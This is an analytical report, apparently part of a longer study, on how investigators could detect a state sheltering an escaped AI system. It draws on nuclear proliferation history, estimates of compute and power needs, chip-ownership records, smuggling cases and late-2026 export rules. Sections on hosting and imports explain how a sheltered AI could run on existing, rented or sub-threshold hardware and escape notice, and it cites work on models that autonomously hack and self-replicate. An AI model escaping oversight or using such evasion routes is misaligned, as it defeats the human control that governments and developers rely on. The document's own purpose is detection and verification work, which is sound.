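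Enrichment experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They argued that the tubes' design and construction suited conventional rockets better than centrifuges, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Iraq already made an 81-millimeter artillery rocket from tubes of the same alloy and size. The tube walls were more than 3 millimeters thick, roughly three times what a rotor of this kind should have. The tubes also had a surface coating that Iraq would probably have had to remove before using them in a centrifuge. The dispute continued because a determined engineer could still have machined the tubes down for use in centrifuges.

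Most of the CIA's evidence that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it was about as likely if the tubes were for rockets. Rocket bodies also need a strong alloy, and Iraq would have hidden a purchase for either use because UN sanctions barred it from importing such tubes for any purpose. If a centrifuge program would conceal its orders 95 percent of the time and a rocket program 90 percent of the time, an analyst could learn almost nothing from concealment about which one was buying. The tubes' dimensions did help distinguish the two uses, and they fit rockets better.

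ElBaradei told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that the IAEA's inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The group that searched the country afterwards found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and concluded that it had probably wanted the tubes for rockets.

The journalist Gareth Porter attributes the failure to a policy climate in which officials assumed that Iraq had active weapons programs. Iraq had hidden a large enrichment effort before 1991, so it was reasonable to start by thinking such programs were likely. That should have led officials to look harder for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, but it seems to have made weak evidence look sufficient to them.

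### How often intelligence estimates have been right

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, studied US assessments of 16 countries suspected of pursuing nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. The United States overestimated nine of them, according to *Weapons grade*, Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study Montgomery later published with Adam Mount, took its 16 cases from 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb. It found that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis.

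Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion after several years in government archives. He reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that US and British estimates of foreign nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, though he treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

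These results conflict less than they appear to. Montgomery gave each country an overall verdict and looked only at suspected proliferators, which are the hard cases. Bollfrass seems to have counted many separate estimates, which can include a lot of easy ones. The results also depend on when the estimates are scored. In 2010 Montgomery thought the American claims about North Korean enrichment looked dubious and counted North Korea among the overestimates. At least part of the American estimate was correct. Hecker saw the centrifuges within months of the conference where Montgomery presented his results, and the Kangson report later dated North Korean enrichment work to the early 2000s.

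Both studies are largely about what states could do or were doing, while *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) tested US judgments of what they intended. Of 199 testable statements from estimates written between 1957 and 1966, such as a prediction that a country would seek nuclear weapons within ten years, close to 80 percent were correct. Accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, according to the study's online appendix. Among statements presented as certain, 6 of 14 were correct in the 1957 and 1958 estimates, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s. The early errors were mostly predictions that a country would seek the bomb when it did not.

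Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures. Better satellites are a weak explanation, because the new ones mostly photographed countries other than those where accuracy improved. Another 54 statements were too vague to score, but their share did not rise over time, so the analysts did not improve their record by hedging. Anyone judging today whether a state shelters an AI has no earlier estimates on that question to learn from, and so is closer to the position of the analysts of 1957, whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

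Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports, even though cross-border trade ought to be easier to watch. British and American agencies watched Khan from the time he began importing parts for Pakistan, and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Estimates were more accurate where IAEA inspections were strict, because inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they check only open facilities. Both findings are discouraging for AI, because most host states would have to import their chips and no international inspectors visit data centers.

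### Programs that never came to light

Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while members of the NPT, and none acquired one before leaving it. (North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before its first test.) Baker finds no known major failure of IAEA inspections in states that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, but he notes that this stronger system has had almost no real tests. He knows of no state that tried to build a secret fuel plant or enrichment plant while under the protocol, and only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons program under it.

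Counts of covert programs omit any that nobody found and no government disclosed. The *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, compiled by Fuhrmann, covers 253 plants and marks those whose owners may have built them in secret, but it cannot include a plant that stayed secret. Such gaps can make outsiders look much better at finding programs than they were. Suppose that states ran 20 covert programs. Outsiders discovered eight, four governments confessed years later, and eight programs ended without leaving a trace. A historian would see 12 programs and conclude that outsiders found two-thirds of them, when the true rate was 40 percent.

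Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed hidden for good. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and both depend on others knowing about the weapons. New leaders also tend to reveal what their predecessors did. These are fair points, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons. The argument about prestige applies poorly to a sheltered AI. A host state would get most of the benefit of the system's work without revealing its source, and publicity would invite demands to shut the system down.

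Even recent discoveries leave it uncertain how much remains hidden. After Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were exposed, concern about further secret plants persisted, and in August 2010 Iran's nuclear chief said that work on another enrichment facility had begun, according to The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*. In 2005, experts at the US National Academies tried to make a very rough estimate of the largest undeclared stockpile or production effort that could escape detection. The same approach makes sense for AI chips, and it does not depend on anyone having been caught.

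### A model of hiding and finding

Past detection rates may also be a poor guide if technology makes hiding easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) presents a simple mathematical model of the contest between hiding and detection.

The model tracks two scores. P measures how much technology helps a state conceal a nuclear weapons program, such as through 3D-printed centrifuge parts or AI models that replace scarce experts. D measures how much technology helps others find it, such as through better satellites or software that flags odd trade. The difference, P − D, is the Relative Advantage Index. The model starts in 2025 with P at 20 and D at 50, so the index is −30. The scores have no natural units, and the starting values reflect the common view that detection is well ahead of concealment.

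P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The ceiling is there because even perfect designs do not remove the need to process tonnes of material. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The chance of detecting a covert attempt is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index)).

In the model, the chance of detection is close to 100 percent when detection is far ahead of hiding, 55 percent when their scores are level, and never below 10 percent. States together begin one covert attempt every 20 years on average. In a variant with "opportunism", that rate can rise fourfold once hiding has a large lead. In another variant, governments improve detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. These improvements also make detection more sensitive to the index.

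The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. The first column shows how quickly P doubles before it nears its ceiling.

| Doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Early improvements | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Early improvements, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
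| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The worst figure, 1.44, corresponds to a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Early improvements nearly eliminate the risk when P grows slowly but hardly help when it grows fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast-growth case, governments would gain more from restricting the enabling technology or reducing states' reasons to want the bomb.

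Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on how many years hiding is ahead. The detection curve is so steep that the chance of detection drops to around 10 percent soon after P overtakes D. Each year after that adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts. Hiding leads for about 3.7 years in the slowest scenario, which gives 0.17 undetected attempts, and for almost nine years in the fastest, which gives 0.40. So the results mostly reflect the assumptions about when P and D cross, and nobody can measure either one. Allison and Herzog say the model is a way to structure the problem, not a forecast.

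Some of the assumptions are questionable. With the index at −30, the formula makes detection today almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq before 1991 or the enrichment hall at Yongbyon. One of the arguments for 0.05 attempts a year relies on four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, so it leaves out any that nobody uncovered. On the other hand, the model allows outsiders only one chance to detect each attempt, while Al Kibar took about six years to build and outsiders took most of that time to detect it.

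The AI in this model is a tool that helps people design and conceal weapons. Allison and Herzog explicitly exclude autonomous systems with goals of their own. Their argument is still relevant to a host state, because a capable AI could help its protector hide things, including the AI's own hardware.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect some distance away. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Uranium particles also last, as samples from Syria showed 17 years after the bombing of Al Kibar. If a host state removed its chips from a building before inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find power lines and cooling equipment but nothing that identified the AI model.

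Nuclear material can also be counted. Uranium or plutonium that leaves one place has to be somewhere else, so inspectors can detect a false declaration by checking the amounts. Early IAEA inspections in North Korea found that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Counting doesn't reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. A country usually needs years to produce enough material for a bomb, and the IAEA typically inspects sensitive material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. But copying a model takes only hours or days, and once there are several copies, seizing one does not end the program.

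Almost every country has promised to declare its nuclear material, so an undeclared enrichment plant is a violation whatever its stated purpose. No treaty requires governments to declare data centers, so hiding one is not a comparable violation.

A nuclear weapons program also usually leads to a test. The international sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. An AI system produces no comparable event that instruments on other continents could detect.

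Chips have one advantage for investigators, because very few companies can make them, while uranium and nuclear equipment come from many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and one firm makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards if they agreed to do so.

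Finding the chips already in use is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Most of these presumably do ordinary commercial work. But as the number of chips needed for dangerous work falls, the facilities become harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check.

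## How much computing hardware a sheltered AI would need

A host state might need anything from a single server to a site that draws as much power as a small city, depending on what the AI was doing. The amount of hardware largely determines which physical signs exist. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 AI chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, while 10,000 need large chiller plants or cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building.

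Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training a new one. Analysts compare different chips by converting their computing capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

### Running one copy

The size of the most advanced commercial models is secret, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. It uses 104 billion of them for each token (a piece of text, usually slightly shorter than a word), according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot AI released an improved version of the same size, K3.1 Pro, in the autumn. 问舟 (2026) reported on the Chinese technology site IT Home that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at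 a computer's command line, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. K3 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a capable system, although an escaped model could be considerably larger.

Memory sets the minimum number of chips, because all of the model's weights have to be loaded at once. K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 20 chips are just enough to hold them. In practice, the model also has to divide evenly among the chips, which raises the number to 32. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Hyperstack, describes running K3 on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which fit in one server, are also enough, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models.

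Weaker systems need even less. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much smaller open-weight model, needs two H100s, at a rental cost of $5 to $8 an hour. It adds that the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and far more hardware.

At these prices, an AI would need roughly $44,000 to $70,000 a year to pay for two H100s, or about $560,000 a year for the 32 chips for K3. A capable system might be able to earn or steal that much without a government's help. At this scale, a host would mainly help by protecting it from being shut down.

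### Running thousands of copies

A copy here means one agent working on its own task. Many copies can share one loaded set of weights, so thousands of copies do not need thousands of times the hardware that one does.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a test that replayed real coding-agent sessions on eight GB300 chips, which are closely related to the B300. The chips handled 48 sessions at once and produced 541 tokens a second in total. Each agent therefore produced about 11 tokens, or roughly eight English words, a second, which is faster than anyone types.

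There are two ways to convert this result into H100s:

- By memory, eight GB300s hold about as much as 32 H100s. If 32 H100s could also support 48 agents, that would be 1.5 agents per chip.
- By peak arithmetic speed, this generation of chips is about 7.5 times as fast as the H100's, according to vLLM (2026) in a February comparison. Eight GB300s would then count as 60 H100-equivalents, or 0.8 agents for each one.

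A fair estimate is therefore about one agent per H100-equivalent, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. In the LMSYS test, a different way of dividing memory among the same eight chips made performance collapse at 16 sessions. Other models may do much better. *RoofLang* (2026) simulated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, on 64 GB300s and found room in memory for 2,048 simultaneous requests with a million tokens of context each, or 32,768 with 64,000 tokens each. That is about 4 and 68 requests per H100-equivalent, respectively. These are upper limits, and running that many agents at once might slow them down.

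If the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident each took about as much computing power to run as K3 and all ran at once, they would have needed the equivalent of very roughly 1,200 H100s. That much hardware could fit in one ordinary commercial building.

### Training a stronger successor

Training K3 from scratch would take much more hardware than running it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. If a model like K3 were trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess at a typical figure, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. On these assumptions, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about two months, and 1,000 would need about a year and a half.

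Training a stronger successor would probably take more computing power. A run ten times as large would occupy 10,000 H100-equivalents for about 18 months, or 100,000 for about two months. These figures exclude the experiments and failed attempts that come before the final run.

But an AI might not need to train a new model from scratch. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 further training on hundreds of kinds of task. LMSYS describes a much smaller training run, which took 12 hours on 64 GB300s, or about 480 H100-equivalents by peak speed. K3's score on a 30-problem mathematics test rose from 13 to 23. Some of the gain may have come from learning to write shorter answers, because the test counted any solution over the length limit as wrong. Still, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could plausibly improve the AI it was running, even if it could not train a new one in a reasonable time.

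The hardware for a large training run does not have to be in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites of 5,000 each. They expect such training to become practical, and suggest that a government could easily afford it even if it cost 30 percent more. Spreading out the hardware would avoid one very conspicuous building, but the smaller sites would need fast connections and there would be heavy data traffic between them.

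They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The training times above are therefore probably overestimates for a host that starts a few years from now.

### Power and floor space

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip, which would mean 120 megawatts for 100,000. The difference is mostly rounding. Both papers cite Nvidia's datasheet for an eight-chip server, which gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts and 100,000 about 130. Cooling adds to the total,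 but servers usually run below their maximum power.

The table combines these figures with the estimates above. Koopmanschap and Barten give the floor space for 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. The other two areas are calculated by assuming that floor space grows in proportion to the number of H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Floor space | Agents like K3 running at once | Time to train a model like K3 |
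|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | One 12-meter container | About 100 | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.3 | 200 square meters | About 1,000 | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 | 2,000 square meters | About 10,000 | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 | 20,000 square meters | About 100,000 | 5 days |

The power figures are for H100s, and newer chips do more with each watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which compounds to about 4.1 times over three years. At that rate, work that takes 10 megawatts today would take about 2.4 in three years, and a 120-megawatt job would take about 29. A 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now could hold about 41,000 after three years without drawing more power.

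A host with recent chips would already have much of this benefit. If a GB300 counts as 7.5 H100s and draws roughly 2 kilowatts with its share of the surrounding equipment, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 2.7 megawatts. Hardware is still improving quickly. vLLM (2026) reported in October that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system handled 7.8 times as much agent work per chip as the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. The gain per watt is probably smaller, because newer chips tend to draw more power.

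### Three ways to house the system

A state could run the AI on chips it already owns. Many governments have a public supercomputer, a military computing center or a state-owned cloud company. One such machine is Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from its operators, explains how to run an earlier and smaller Kimi model on a single eight-chip server. Nothing suggests that this is anything but ordinary research computing, and a sheltered AI would be hard to notice because it could look the same. The state would not have to import or build anything, and if the machine was already busy, its power draw would barely change. The best clues would come from the staff who run the machine and from displaced users, such as researchers who lost their computing time without a convincing explanation.

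Newly acquired chips would leave more evidence, because somebody has to order, ship, pay for and install them. A small purchase could still be inconspicuous, since one server with eight B300s is enough for K3. Even a larger purchase might not require a new building, because a government could clear out part of an existing data center, although it might have to upgrade the cooling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data-center power goes to work other than AI. New construction becomes much more likely if the state wants tens of thousands of chips in one place.

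The third possibility is to rent computing in another country through a state company, a university or a front. The host state would then have no unusual building or power draw at home. The cloud provider would hold the evidence, because it knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and where the traffic goes. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year, which most governments could afford but might have trouble hiding in their accounts. Renting gives the AI weaker protection, because the provider or its government could cut off the service. It makes most sense as a temporary measure or as a backup for a copy kept at home.

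A host could combine these arrangements. It might keep one copy on a military server, run most of the agents on rented chips, and buy its own hardware later. An observer who found only one of these parts could then underestimate the size of the whole operation.

### Why imports and construction may come late

Unlike Syria, which needed years to build its reactor, a state sheltering an AI could start with the chips it already had. Copying K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Hyperstack had the model answering requests eleven minutes after starting it. Setting up an unfamiliar system would take longer, and a large unreleased model might need software that the host did not have. But the delay would probably be days or weeks, while ordering chips usually takes months and building a data center often takes more than a year.

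A government that offered refuge at short notice would therefore almost certainly use existing or rented capacity. It would import hardware or build facilities later, if it decided that the AI was worth more hardware. It might never do so if a few hundred chips were enough for what both sides wanted.

For this reason, a lack of unusual imports in the months before an AI escaped is almost no evidence of whether a state is sheltering it. Imports after the escape are somewhat more informative, particularly if the state had no published plans for them. But governments order many AI chips for ordinary reasons, and some of those orders will follow an escape by coincidence.

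But a state that lost control of a model it had built or stolen would already have the hardware, and outsiders might have known about the purchases and the building for years.

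## Unexplained imports of AI chips

A host state that outgrows its existing hardware will almost certainly have to buy more from abroad, because very few companies can make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. They consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible at present because it would be too large and complex. China is a partial exception because it makes some AI chips itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, however, its leading chip company, Huawei, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

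AI chips are also scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing this year. Suppliers with more orders than they can fill risk little by questioning an unfamiliar buyer, but a shortage also makes smuggling more profitable.

An import is unexplained when outsiders cannot match the chips to a known owner, building or use. Whether they can do so depends on the records a chip leaves on its way to the data center.

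### Records from factory to data center

Nvidia and other designers often sell chips to server manufacturers, which sell finished servers to cloud companies or distributors. Each step creates a record, but different organizations hold the records and few of them are public. (Payments leave a separate trail through banks.)

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Orders for processors, memory and packaging | A few suppliers | Does not name the final user |
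| First sale | Invoices and revenue reports | The chip designer | The buyer is often a server manufacturer |
| Export license | Application naming the user and purpose | The exporting government | Many sales need no license |
| Shipping | Customs declarations | Customs agencies in both countries | Broad categories and false declarations |
| Resale | Contracts and company registers | Distributors and local authorities | Real owners may be hard to identify |
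| Installation | Inspection reports and equipment lists | The manufacturer and the data center's operator | Usually shows one moment only |
| Maintenance | Warranty claims and repair requests | The manufacturer and service firms | An owner can go without support |

Most public estimates of the number of AI chips start from the first sale. Epoch AI, for example, bases its estimates on company revenue and chip prices. It explains that Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, so a chip may spend weeks or months with a server manufacturer, in transit or in storage before anyone installs it. There are therefore ordinary reasons why, at any given time, many chips have been sold but are not yet in a data center.

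Customs data show which country the hardware entered, but not exactly what it was. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its servers under customs code 8471.50 and its separate AI processors under 8473.30. Other computers and parts share these codes, so the code alone does not distinguish an AI server from cheap laptops. Price and weight help, since an AI server costs far more per kilogram.

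Installation records are more useful because somebody has looked at the machines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a Chinese broker's $120 million order that was so large it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Smaller orders may not get the same attention. In October 2026, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

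### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to owners. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's separate estimates in that unit add up to the traced total. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The 71 percent share is about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, and adding the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI brings the figure to 15.7 million.

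| Owner, end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest technology companies | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% |
| All others | 3.36 | 17% |

The last row is the relevant one for hidden clusters, though most of it probably has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own a majority of the Nvidia hardware in this group. Other owners include national AI projects and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The row presumably also includes the chips that smugglers took to China.

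Still, a host state's hardware could easily fit in it. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run roughly 1,000 agents, would be 0.03 percent of the 3.36 million. Even for CoreWeave, which publishes a lot about its hardware, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 811,000 to 866,000, a difference larger than five clusters of 10,000.

Chips with a known owner may also have a hidden user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so chips that a host state rented from Amazon would appear under Amazon. The database also does not give the chips' locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of the world total, although it had looked only for large sites.

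In October 2026 Epoch AI released a newer database, built from customs records and domestic production, that covers where computing capacity is located. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. China's share is larger here than in the ownership table. Smuggled chips could account for much of the difference, though the two databases use different methods and dates.

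The totals are also going out of date quickly, because the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and a 17 percent remainder would be more than 8 million.

### Three smuggling cases

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling cases provide the best evidence of how outsiders notice diverted chips, though most of the claims below are allegations.

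In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people who worked for the American server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through an intermediary that the indictment calls Company-1. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all of it in April and May 2025. Prosecutors infer that most of the rest went there too, because Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. An analyst studying a suspected host state would likewise compare the servers bought with the buyers' capacity to store or use them.

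*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the defendants also allegedly used fake equipment to mislead a US inspector. The Commerce Department had put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the charges became public. In October 2026, federal authorities also arrested a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

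The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 processors, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The missing 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion and be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed's complex ownership and concluded that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

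US inspectors found Nvidia equipment still sealed at a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*. The sealed boxes could mean that the company planned to ship the equipment elsewhere, or that it was waiting for power or cooling. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* reports that the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and that no public charges were known as of December 1, 2026. A week later, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The first public charge thus came about two years after officials became suspicious.

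The third case is much smaller. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over the export of 74 servers to China. Taiwanese authorities stopped another 56, worth more than $15 million, at the border. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that the group allegedly forged documents and staged a fake audit of a data center. Prosecutors had to rely on offenses such as breach of trust because breaking US export controls is not a crime in Taiwan. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, normally eight to a server, so any one of the 74 could probably have run a model like Kimi K3.

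Customs officers also catch some shipments without a long investigation. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 server units worth 52.9 million ringgit declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure, reported in October, of servers declared as electric components. In both cases the servers were bound for another Asian country.

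Public records can reveal even small purchases. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. A host state would have more reason than these buyers to keep its purchases out of public tender records.

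### How much smuggling goes undetected

Using two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world total and roughly a third of China's computing capacity.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts with chips diverted from the legal market. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them involving Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for unreported cases. Its central guess is that reported cases cover 25 percent of diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

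The estimated total depends largely on what share of the chips is reported. With no reduction for doubtful allegations, 300,000 reported H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if reports cover 80 percent of the chips, and 3 million if they cover 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and says it cannot tell from the evidence which is closer to the truth.

The second method begins with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists had counted roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024 and learned how many chips some of them handled. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume per seller, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000, with an even wider range. The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring because their main assumptions differ. But they share some of the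 same cases, and both could miss a scheme that uses no brokers and has no outside customers.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS researchers estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The three estimates are not independent, because the ChinaTalk analyst built on the CNAS work and Epoch AI's market estimate also follows it.

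Customs data offer a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds the gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, the servers may not all contain AI chips, and some of the gap could have other causes, because two countries often record the same trade differently when goods pass through a third.

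This comparison works only if one of the two countries records the trade accurately. Chinese importers had little reason to lie to their own customs agency, since they were breaking US law but not Chinese law. A host state controls its customs agency and could leave a sensitive shipment out of the published figures. Investigators would then have only the exporting country's records.

### Export controls in late 2026

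Until recently, a Chinese company could legally use chips it could not import by renting them in another country. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this practice. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been using data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models.

The rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), makes three changes that matter here:

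- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the exporter must still report the sale.
- Exporters anywhere need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license.
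- The Commerce Department has formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The withdrawn parts include the export category for model weights.

The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Kimi K3 runs on 32 H100s, so a sheltered AI could operate well below the threshold. The restriction on renting also does not apply to customers from countries outside the embargo list.

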